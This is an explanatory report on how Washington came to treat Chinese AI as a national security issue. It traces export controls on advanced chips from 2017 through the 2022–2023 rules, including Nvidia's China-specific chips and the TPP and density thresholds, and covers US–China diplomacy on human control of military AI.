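# AI as a National Security Issue in US–China Relations: Effects on Export Controls and Diplomacy

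## What it means to treat AI as a security issue, and how export controls work

On Monday, November 16, 2026, the US government further limited China's access to advanced computer chips with a rule on renting computing power from data centers in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced the rule the same day in its *News and Updates*. That Friday, back from a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI), according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

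Both events belong to a policy that took shape from about 2017. Since then Washington has treated Chinese AI mainly as a matter of national security, and much less as a matter of trade, science or consumer safety. This emphasis, the security framing, shows most clearly in export controls, which limit what Chinese buyers can obtain, and in government talks about military uses of AI. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the term now appears in its rules.

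### How an issue becomes a security issue

International relations scholars use the term "securitization" for the process by which officials present something as a threat and so win acceptance for exceptional measures. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. They define securitization as a successful "speech act" (quoted in Stritzel 2007). E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that term by comparison with a bet or a promise, which a person makes by saying the words.

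The process begins when someone with standing, usually an official, describes a danger and names what it threatens, such as a nation's survival or its way of life. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the government can take measures that people would otherwise have resisted.

Whether a security argument succeeds depends largely on its audience, and there may be more than one. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* gives the example of Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Prime Minister Tony Blair did not persuade the public, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. For chip controls, the possible audiences include Congress, allied governments and the companies that lose sales, and they may disagree.

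Securitizing an issue differs from noticing a real threat. Realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power, assume that some things are objectively dangerous and that states respond to them. Securitization theorists study how speaker and audience come to agree that something is a danger. People can agree on a danger that does not exist, as when most Americans came to believe that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction, and a real danger may never get onto the security agenda. The statement that Washington securitized AI is therefore a claim about how a policy became possible, and it leaves open whether Chinese military AI threatens the United States.

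Nobody has settled how to tell when an audience has accepted a claim, which is a problem for any attempt to apply the theory to AI. One proposal in the literature that *‘Securitization’ revisited* surveys is to treat a change of policy as evidence of acceptance. But policies change by degrees, and the test is circular if the aim is to explain the policy, because the new controls would serve as proof of the securitization that supposedly produced them. Independent evidence has to come from sources such as votes, allied decisions, or sales that a government gave up at a cost to itself.

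### Why chips became the point of control

AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Software that finds tumors in medical scans and software that finds vehicles in satellite photographs can learn in much the same way, on the same hardware. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) lists dual use first among the reasons writers give for treating AI as a security issue. The others are that AI is spreading through nearly every industry, that its future uses are unclear, and that digital technology is harder to contain within borders than a missile.

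Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms travel as files, and researchers publish many of their methods. Computing power depends on chips, which someone has to manufacture and ship. Physical goods are easier to control, which largely explains why export controls came to focus on chips.

Officials can also count chips and measure their performance, while no comparable measure exists for an idea in a research paper. The United States uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. A regulator can write a limit in those units, and a laboratory can check whether a chip falls under it.

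Finally, few firms can make the most advanced chips. According to the textbook chapter *High Technology Competition*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each machine costs $150 million to $200 million, and a new chip plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes three to five years to build. A government that can influence a few companies can therefore influence the whole supply. Neither TSMC nor ASML is American, so Washington needed a legal device to reach them.

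Controlling chips does not remove the dual-use problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists AI, communications products, medical devices and weapons among the applications of advanced semiconductors, and counting the chips in a shipment does not show an official what the buyer will use them for. US export controls were long based on the assumption that there was a clear line between military and civilian users, and for years BIS waived license requirements for many sensitive goods bound for civilian industries in China. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reported that some experts believe China blurs that line. If they are right, a regulator is left with the unattractive choice of refusing civilian buyers as well or relying on the buyer's word.

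### The law and its tools

Congress created the first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls in 1949, as the Cold War set in. As Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, Congress later let the governing statute lapse repeatedly, and presidents kept the controls in force for nearly all of the period from 1994 to 2018 by declaring a national emergency. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced this arrangement with permanent authority. The legal basis for chip controls is therefore now ordinary administration, though their reach into commercial trade may still make them an "exceptional measure".

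The act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, directs the government to preserve American military superiority and to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. But it also requires officials to consider the effect on the US economy before restricting exports, and it states that national security depends on technological leadership, which requires American companies to compete in world markets. An official can therefore cite national security either to block a sale or to allow one. In January 2026, BIS eased its review of some chip sales to China and justified the change by the security benefits of American leadership in AI (Federal Register, 2026). The phrase "national security" in a rule is thus weak evidence of why the government acted.

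BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which can require a license for several separate reasons. Any one of them is enough.

The most familiar reason an export needs a license is the item itself. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled product a classification number and the government's reasons for controlling it. The exporter looks up the number and then checks the destination, because the same product may need a license for some countries but not others.

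A license requirement can also depend on who receives the goods. The Entity List names foreign organizations that may receive controlled goods only under license. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction. According to BIS's *Entity List* guide, the grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. For some listed organizations, the requirement covers everything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that appear on no control list. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury generally decides who goes on the list.

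An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the product. It can restrict an unlisted item bound for a military purpose, and it usually applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of that purpose. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the remote access rule of November 2026 is an end-use control, which depends on whether a data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

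The foreign direct product rule is the device that reaches companies such as TSMC. US jurisdiction covers goods of American origin, goods shipped from the United States and, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, foreign goods with at least 25% American content, or 10% for sanctioned destinations. The foreign direct product rule goes further, because a product may contain no American parts at all and still fall under it. The rule comes in several versions. The one that Congress wrote for Iran in 2024 shows the usual logic:

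- The product must be the direct result of specified US technology or software, or it must come from a plant whose essential equipment is.
- The exporter must know that the product is going to the target country or into something made there.

Both conditions must hold. The part about plants makes the rule powerful in the chip industry because factories around the world use American tools.

US export controls can cover foreign-made goods sold by foreign companies. Between 2020 and 2024, the German company Bosch sold about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese technology company Huawei and its affiliates, which were on the Entity List. The sensors are used in phones, wearable devices and cars. In June 2026, Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million, according to BIS.

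Once a license requirement applies, the outcome depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without a default answer. Either policy can lead to approval or refusal, but the choice of policy also affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved certain chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

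### One shipment through the system

Suppose a company in California wants to sell 1,000 AI chips to a cloud-computing firm in Shanghai. Each chip has a TPP of 16,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. These figures are close to those of Nvidia's H200, an example given in the January 2026 rule.

The company first classifies the chip and finds that any sale to China needs a license. It then finds that the chip is below both limits in the Federal Register, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. If the chip was also on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, the application can qualify for case-by-case review.

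Next the company screens the buyer. If the Shanghai firm is on the Entity List, a second review policy applies alongside the first, and BIS refuses the license if either policy requires denial. The company must also confirm that the sale does not involve a military or other prohibited end use.

The company must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It must report how many units it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, because total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half that number. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from any of eight places, including China and Russia. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before they are exported. Some of these conditions guard against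 misuse. The ones about supply and factory capacity look more like industrial policy, although BIS presents them as security measures too.

BIS has nine days to act on the application or refer it to other departments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review it, and a department that gives no recommendation within 30 days is treated as having no objection. Disputes go through two committees, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and then to the president. Fergusson and colleagues write that the stages before the president have a 90-day limit, but requests for information can pause the count, and the president has no deadline.

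The presumption of denial still applies if the company instead ships the same chips to Shanghai directly from a factory in Taiwan, because the easier review covers only exports from the United States. It also applies if the buyer is the Shanghai firm's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS repeated in May 2026 that such a sale needs a license wherever the subsidiary is located, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*.

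A company that exports without a required license risks heavy penalties. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, sent machines worth about $126 million to its Korean unit for assembly and then on to a Chinese company on the Entity List. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. Criminal convictions can bring up to 20 years in prison.

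### The terms of diplomacy

Washington can impose export controls alone, but limits on military AI need some understanding with Beijing. Records of US–China talks on those limits use specialized terms.

Strategic stability means that rival nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race. It depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back. A technology that helps one side find the other's missiles or submarines can weaken that confidence even before anyone uses it.

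A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Advance notice of a missile test is another.

Participants in official talks speak for their governments and can make commitments on their behalf. A track two dialogue brings together experts outside government, often scholars and retired officers, who can try out ideas that serving officials could not safely raise. The results may inform policy, but no government has to act on them.

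A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting. Each side chooses what to include, so a point in both readouts is better evidence of agreement than a point in only one. For example, in November 2024 the White House said that the US and Chinese leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's summary included the same point, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

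## AI becomes a national security issue in China policy, 2017 to 2021

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). Long passages of the plan deal with farms, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly.

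The State Council also justified the plan on security grounds, calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and writing that China's national security situation had become more complex. As evidence, it cited other developed countries' AI strategies and China's own weaknesses, including in core algorithms and high-end chips. It called for state planning, large research projects and closer ties between civilian and military AI research. Chinese leaders were therefore presenting AI partly as a security matter before Washington had an AI policy toward China. *Küresel Teknoloji Liderliği Rekabetinde Yarı İletkenler* (Yıldız, 2026) finds that both governments also came to treat the whole semiconductor supply chain as a matter of national security.

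### The American strategies of 2017 and 2018

In December 2017, the Trump administration published its National Security Strategy, a document in which a president sets out the main threats to the country. According to Yıldız, it was the first such document to define China as a rival that threatened American interests and security.

AI had a small place in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017). It first appears in the chapter on prosperity, in a list of technologies "critical to economic growth and security" that also includes gene editing and new materials. The strategy then accuses China of stealing American intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars every year. It connects China with AI most directly in a passage on propaganda and information, which says that Beijing uses AI to rate its citizens' loyalty and that the ratings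 help determine who gets which jobs. The strategy cites no source for either accusation.

To protect American technology, the White House proposed stricter screening of foreign investment, more counterintelligence work and possible visa limits for foreign science students. These measures would have applied equally to biotechnology and AI. In January 2018 the trade publication C4ISRNET (2018) wrote that AI was officially a national priority but the administration's plans for advancing it remained unclear.

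The Pentagon's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) calls China a "strategic competitor" and lists AI among the technologies that will allow the United States to "fight and win the wars of the future". It argues that commercial companies will develop much of this technology, so rivals will be able to get it too, and America's advantage in conventional forces could shrink. The argument does not depend on what China had already built, and the document describes no Chinese AI weapon.

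In a separate AI strategy, also dated 2018, the Department of Defense described the threat more directly. It wrote that China and Russia in particular were "making significant investments in AI for military purposes", and that these threatened to erode American advantages, but it gave no amounts. In both documents the department mainly wanted to adopt AI faster itself, and it set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to do so. In the defense strategy it also mentioned protecting the American innovation base, but left others to decide how.

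### A mandate to control emerging technologies

In August 2018, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defense bill. The same bill strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for a commission that advises Congress on China, attributes both changes to worry about China's industrial policies and to Chinese efforts to acquire sensitive technology.

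Rafaelof describes a bipartisan consensus on these risks. The bill passed 359 to 54 in the House and 87 to 10 in the Senate, but those margins are weak evidence that Congress had accepted a security argument about technology. The bill also authorized the whole military budget, and few members would have rejected that over export controls.

The act requires a permanent process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but not covered by existing control lists. Hanke (2021) explained in testimony to the same commission that foundational technologies are mature ones that regulators had already downgraded as less sensitive, although American companies still had know-how of security value.

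Under the U.S. Code, officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether an export control would hold back its development in the United States, and whether the control would slow its spread. Once they identify a technology, the Commerce Department must at least require a license for exports to countries under an American arms embargo. This requirement covers China, which has been under an embargo since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, although the section does not name it.

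The section was a poor fit for chips because it was written mainly for know-how. Commerce does not have to require a license when a company sells a finished product and the associated technology on the terms it generally offers its customers. Officials look more closely at joint ventures and may ask who owns the foreign partner.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began work on its list of emerging technologies on November 19, 2018, with *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. The notice proposed 14 broad categories for discussion and invited comments, but imposed no controls. Under AI it listed 11 examples, including speech recognition, machine translation and game playing. The last two were "AI cloud technologies" and "AI chipsets". Both later became central to US policy, but in 2018 BIS gave them no more weight than the other examples.

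Companies, academics and other experts sent 246 responses, and then the process slowed. Wolf (2021), who had once run export control policy at Commerce, told the commission that identifying such technologies was a challenge. AI was difficult because it has both civilian and military uses, so a rule on "computer vision" would have covered medical as well as military software.

The results up to mid-2021 were modest. In January 2020, BIS placed a temporary control on certain AI software for analyzing geospatial images, such as satellite photographs, but it never said whether this belonged to the list Congress had ordered. That June it controlled 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and toxins. The expert committee meant to help first met under its new mandate in May 2020.

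By June 2021 both lists were still unfinished, and Rafaelof wrote that Commerce had failed to meet its responsibilities. The delay also weakened investment screening, because listing a technology would have triggered mandatory reviews. American AI startups raised just over $17 billion from foreign investors in 2019 and 2020, and Rafaelof argued that some of those deals would probably have gone to CFIUS if the definitions had been clear.

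President Trump's main order on AI, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), signed on February 11, was still largely about science and the economy. It told agencies to favor AI in their research budgets, open up government data and train workers. The order said the United States already led the world in AI research and called American leadership in AI "of paramount importance" to economic and national security. It also called for protecting American AI from "strategic competitors", but it did not name China or present evidence of a particular threat.

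### Military-civil fusion and the dispute over it

Private companies were responsible for much of China's progress in AI. It was harder to argue for restricting them, because a company that sells face recognition to banks does not look like an arms maker. American officials based their case on military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between its civilian economy and its armed forces.

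The State Council set out the policy publicly in its 2017 AI plan. It called for regular contact between universities, companies and military industry, AI to support command decisions and defense equipment, and the transfer of technology in both directions between civilian and military users. Rafaelof writes that military-civil fusion blurs the line between academic collaboration, business partnerships and defense research.

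Some officials went further and said that all Chinese companies and researchers had a legal duty to share technology with the military. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made this claim in San Francisco in January 2020. If that is right, a sale to any Chinese AI firm is potentially a sale to the military, and officials need no evidence about the particular company to treat it that way.

The 2017 plan itself only weakly supports such a sweeping claim. Its section on fusion consists of instructions to "strengthen", "establish" and "encourage", which suggests that many of the links did not yet exist or did not work well. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, and Lorand Laskai argued more broadly that fusion was still incomplete and faced serious obstacles, and that American officials often described it as more complete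 than it was.

The companies also had commercial reasons for their work. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, noted that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) described a private boom in self-driving cars, chatbots and financial software alongside the official interest. The State Council listed "market-dominant" development among its principles and let companies choose much of the technology.

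Chinese law also does not clearly contain the duty that Pompeo described. American officials often cited the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organizations to support state intelligence work. This requirement is a serious concern for anyone who gives a Chinese company access to sensitive data, but it is different from a general duty to hand over technology to the army.

Purchasing records are better evidence of what happened in practice. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, so the American concern had a real basis. But the military was buying from particular firms under contract, which is much less than having access to the whole industry. Only 8% of the 273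 suppliers identified appeared on US export control or sanctions lists. The lists therefore missed most of the known suppliers, while the broad version of the fusion argument cast suspicion on many other firms.

The United States also wants its armed forces to use civilian technology. The 2018 defense strategy called for "rapid application of commercial breakthroughs" in AI, and the White House wanted partnerships that would direct private research toward military needs. The main difference is that a Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse than an American one. Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video after its employees protested. The evidence supports caution about Chinese AI firms, because any of them might come under pressure to help the military, but it does not show that all of them were doing so.

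### The first controls on companies

While the technology lists stalled, the government relied more and more on the Entity List. Rafaelof notes that this gave BIS wide discretion. BIS could restrict a company without first defining AI or deciding which kinds were dangerous.

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019. American officials had warned for years that China could spy through Huawei's network equipment, but the formal grounds centered on a criminal case in which prosecutors accused Huawei of evading US sanctions on Iran. AI was not the stated reason, although Huawei was designing AI chips at the time. American suppliers stood to lose a customer that had bought about $11 billion of their components in 2018. About a week after the listing, Trump said that Huawei might become part of a trade deal, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as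 a non-negotiable security threat.

In 2020, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, so foreign chipmakers such as TSMC needed a license to make chips for the company. This cut Huawei off from its main source of advanced processors, including those for AI. But the rule depended on who the customer was, so TSMC could still make an equally powerful chip for a different Chinese company.

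In October 2019, BIS listed 28 Chinese organizations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The other eight were companies, among them some of the best-known names in Chinese AI:

- SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which specialize in face recognition
- iFlytek, which makes speech recognition software
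- Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras

BIS said that the 28 entities had taken part in human rights abuses, including mass detention and high-technology surveillance. The listing was connected to China's official AI policy, since the 2017 plan had called for biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products", but BIS was objecting to what the Chinese police did to people in China. Rafaelof counts human rights among the more recent grounds for listing, alongside traditional ones such as advancing a foreign military. Washington therefore justified its first restrictions on a group of leading Chinese AI companies on foreign policy grounds, citing repression, and did not claim that their software endangered American forces.

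The third case was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which BIS listed in December 2020. This time BIS cited military-civil fusion and the company's alleged ties to China's defense industry, which SMIC denied. BIS set a presumption of denial for license applications covering equipment uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, then close to the most advanced level. It would review other applications case by case.

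The SMIC listing most resembled the later chip controls, because BIS drew a technical line between ordinary and advanced manufacturing. But that line applied only to SMIC and its affiliates. Other Chinese chipmakers could still buy the same machines if they were not on the list and no other control applied. None of the three actions limited how much computing power China as a whole could buy, and AI companies that were not on the list could generally still buy the most powerful American processors.

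In 19 months, BIS had acted against Chinese technology companies over sanctions evasion, human rights and military ties. Officials may have been responding to three separate problems, or they may have already wanted to restrain China's technology industry and used whichever ground they could best defend in each case. The public record fits both explanations, and the law did not require officials to choose a single rationale.

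### The National Security Commission on AI

The 2018 defense bill also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In its final report of March 2021, the commission presented Chinese AI as a threat to American security, prosperity and values. It judged China to be a peer of the United States in many areas of AI and took seriously Beijing's ambition to lead the world by 2030, which the State Council had stated in its 2017 plan.

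The commission worried that the American technological lead was shrinking and that foreign efforts to acquire American technology were increasing. NSCAI (2021) asked the government to modernize export controls and investment screening and to protect American research. It also warned against "hindering the free flow of commerce" and open research, which it considered strengths of the American system.

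The commission's advice on chips was more aggressive. It wanted the United States to work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the most advanced machines for printing circuits, to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations behind. This would have applied to the whole country, regardless of what individual companies had done. BIS took a similar approach in October 2022, when it restricted chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole.

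## The chip controls of 2022 to January 2025

The National Security Commission on AI had advised Washington to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations behind. On September 16, 2022, President Joe Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, set a more ambitious goal in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, described the old approach as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed "to stay only a couple of generations ahead". He said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

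Under a sliding scale, officials loosen the limits as technology advances, because today's best chip will be two generations old within a few years. If officials instead want the largest possible lead, they have no reason to loosen the limits and no standard for deciding when the lead is large enough.

Sullivan's reasons were both military and economic. He said computing was driving military modernization as well as growth, and he called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy a "national security imperative". He also said the technology restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and in time weaken its forces on the battlefield. He offered no evidence about what the Chinese military was doing with American chips.

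In October, Sullivan spoke at Georgetown University and described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a narrow set of technologies. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks had used the phrase in 2018 to argue against broad restrictions. Sullivan told the students that the dispute was with China's government and should "not become Americans vs. Chinese", according to Georgetown University's *National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Unveils Biden's National Security Strategy*. A small yard is hard to reconcile with his other goal, the largest possible lead, because officials pursuing that lead can always justify one more control if it would slow China down.

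### The rule of October 7, 2022

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the policy into law with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using it to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to surveil Chinese citizens.

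The most specific evidence concerned two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, in which China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors. BIS believed that both were used for nuclear weapons work, a finding that dated from 2015. On AI, BIS cited China's aim of leading the world by 2030 and listed military uses in general terms, but it did not identify a particular Chinese AI weapon.

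BIS argued that adding such laboratories to the Entity List one by one was no longer adequate, because military-civil fusion had made it harder for exporters to tell which goods would end up in restricted uses. The new chip control therefore required a license for exports to any buyer in China, including civilian ones such as hospitals.

A chip came under the control if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
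- Its processing performance, on a measure close to today's TPP, was 4,800 or more.

BIS would review most license applications with a presumption of denial. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to chips that TSMC and other foreign companies made with American technology. BIS also restricted goods for any Chinese supercomputer that reached 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a cube 35 feet on a side.

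Another set of limits concerned China's ability to make its own chips. Suppliers needed a license for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if they knew it would help make chips at a Chinese plant that produced any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors
- NAND flash memory, which stores data, with 128 layers or more
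- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometers or below

A supplier who did not know how advanced the plant was still needed a license for chipmaking machines, materials and software.

The restrictions on "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, went further. US persons needed a license to ship, help ship or service goods for these plants, even when the goods were entirely foreign and outside US jurisdiction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on its power over Americans who support programs for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that advanced chips could contribute to nuclear weapons and missiles. An American technician who repaired a Dutch machine in a Chinese memory plant without a license could therefore break a rule about such weapons. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS acknowledged that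 some of this work might be unrelated to those weapons, but saw a "significant possibility" of a connection.

BIS also extended its controls over foreign-made goods destined for 28 organizations already on the Entity List. They included supercomputing centers and military universities, as well as SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek and Dahua, which BIS had listed in 2019 over repression in Xinjiang. BIS kept the human rights argument in the 2022 rule, whose stated purposes included countering surveillance, but the rule was mainly about military power.

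For the new equipment controls, BIS declined to use the 2018 process for emerging technologies, which includes public notice and comment. It cited the "urgent need" to counter China and asked for comments only after it had acted. When companies complained, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and machines. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify skipping consultation for almost any export control.

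### Why Nvidia could redesign its chips

BIS introduced the name TPP only in October 2023, together with a clearer definition of the measure behind the 2022 processing limit:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic arithmetic of a neural network. The formula starts with a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

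Many chips can work at several bit lengths, and BIS uses the one that gives the highest result. It also ignores "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that can double the speed listed on a chip's data sheet.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, a widely used AI chip, lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits without sparsity. That is 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, so the TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, which gives the same TPP. The A100 was 4% above the processing limit, and its link speed of 600 gigabytes per second was exactly at the other limit. BIS seems to have set both limits with this chip in mind.

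But the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by changing one feature. For its Chinese model, the A800, it cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and left the other main specifications almost unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The A800's TPP was still 4,992, but the slower link made it legal to sell in China.

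BIS had warned Nvidia by letter in August 2022 that it would need licenses to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* reported that production of the A800 began in the third quarter of that year, so Nvidia was producing a substitute at about the time BIS published the limits.

The H800, a version of the H100 for China, showed the gap more clearly. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times that of the banned A100. Its link speed was 400 gigabytes per second, so it was also legal. Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

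Measuring link speed had a technical justification, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave chips waiting for data. The test also spared fast chips that were poorly suited to large clusters. But slower links make training less efficient and don't prevent it, because engineers can reorganize the work so that the chips exchange less data. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023 Chinese users were training AI on the H800 without significant problems.

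### The revision of October 2023

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test, so the A800 and H800 needed a license on processing power alone. It kept the TPP limit of 4,800 and added a second measure, performance density, to "preempt future workarounds". Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the parts made with advanced, non-planar transistors.

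The new measure dealt with an obvious way around the TPP limit of 4,800. A manufacturer could divide an H800 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 3,960, and a buyer could connect them again. But each chip would still have a density of about 19, and BIS now required a license for data-center chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Dividing the H800 into ten chips would put each one just below 1,600 and avoid this requirement, although connecting ten times as many chips would be expensive and inefficient.

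BIS also required companies to notify the government before selling China certain data-center chips that fell below these limits, and the government had 25 days to object. This requirement covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. BIS had concluded that some chips not covered by the 2022 rule were nearly as good for training AI as those it covered.

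Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside even the notification band. It performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below the lower limit of 2,400. Dividing that by the chip's area of about 814 square millimeters gives a density of 2.9, under the density limit of 3.2. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described the company as "perfectly straddling the line".

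The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the processing power of the later H200 at more than six times that of the H20. That is consistent with the H20's TPP of 2,368, since *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the H200's TPP as 15,840, or 6.7 times as much.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
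|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License required | License required |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | License required |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | License required |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

Nvidia achieved the H20's low density by disabling much of the processing capacity on a full-size piece of silicon. It could also restore fast links, since BIS no longer measured them, and give the chip very fast memory. These features made the H20 better at inference, or running a finished model, than one would expect from its TPP. BIS had written both rules mainly with training in mind. The Trump administration began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025.

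The revision also affected some consumer products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* lists the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, among the products the new limits covered, although exporters could also use the notification procedure for such cards.

BIS had learned from press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad, so it required licenses to export the most powerful chips to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Officials would presume approval for most buyers there, but denial for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS also asked cloud providers to comment on possible further rules, including a duty to verify their customers' identities.

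BIS also shifted its justification for the controls. In 2022 it wrote mostly about supercomputers and weapons design. In 2023 it put more emphasis on "large dual-use AI foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models, and listed target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks among the possible applications.

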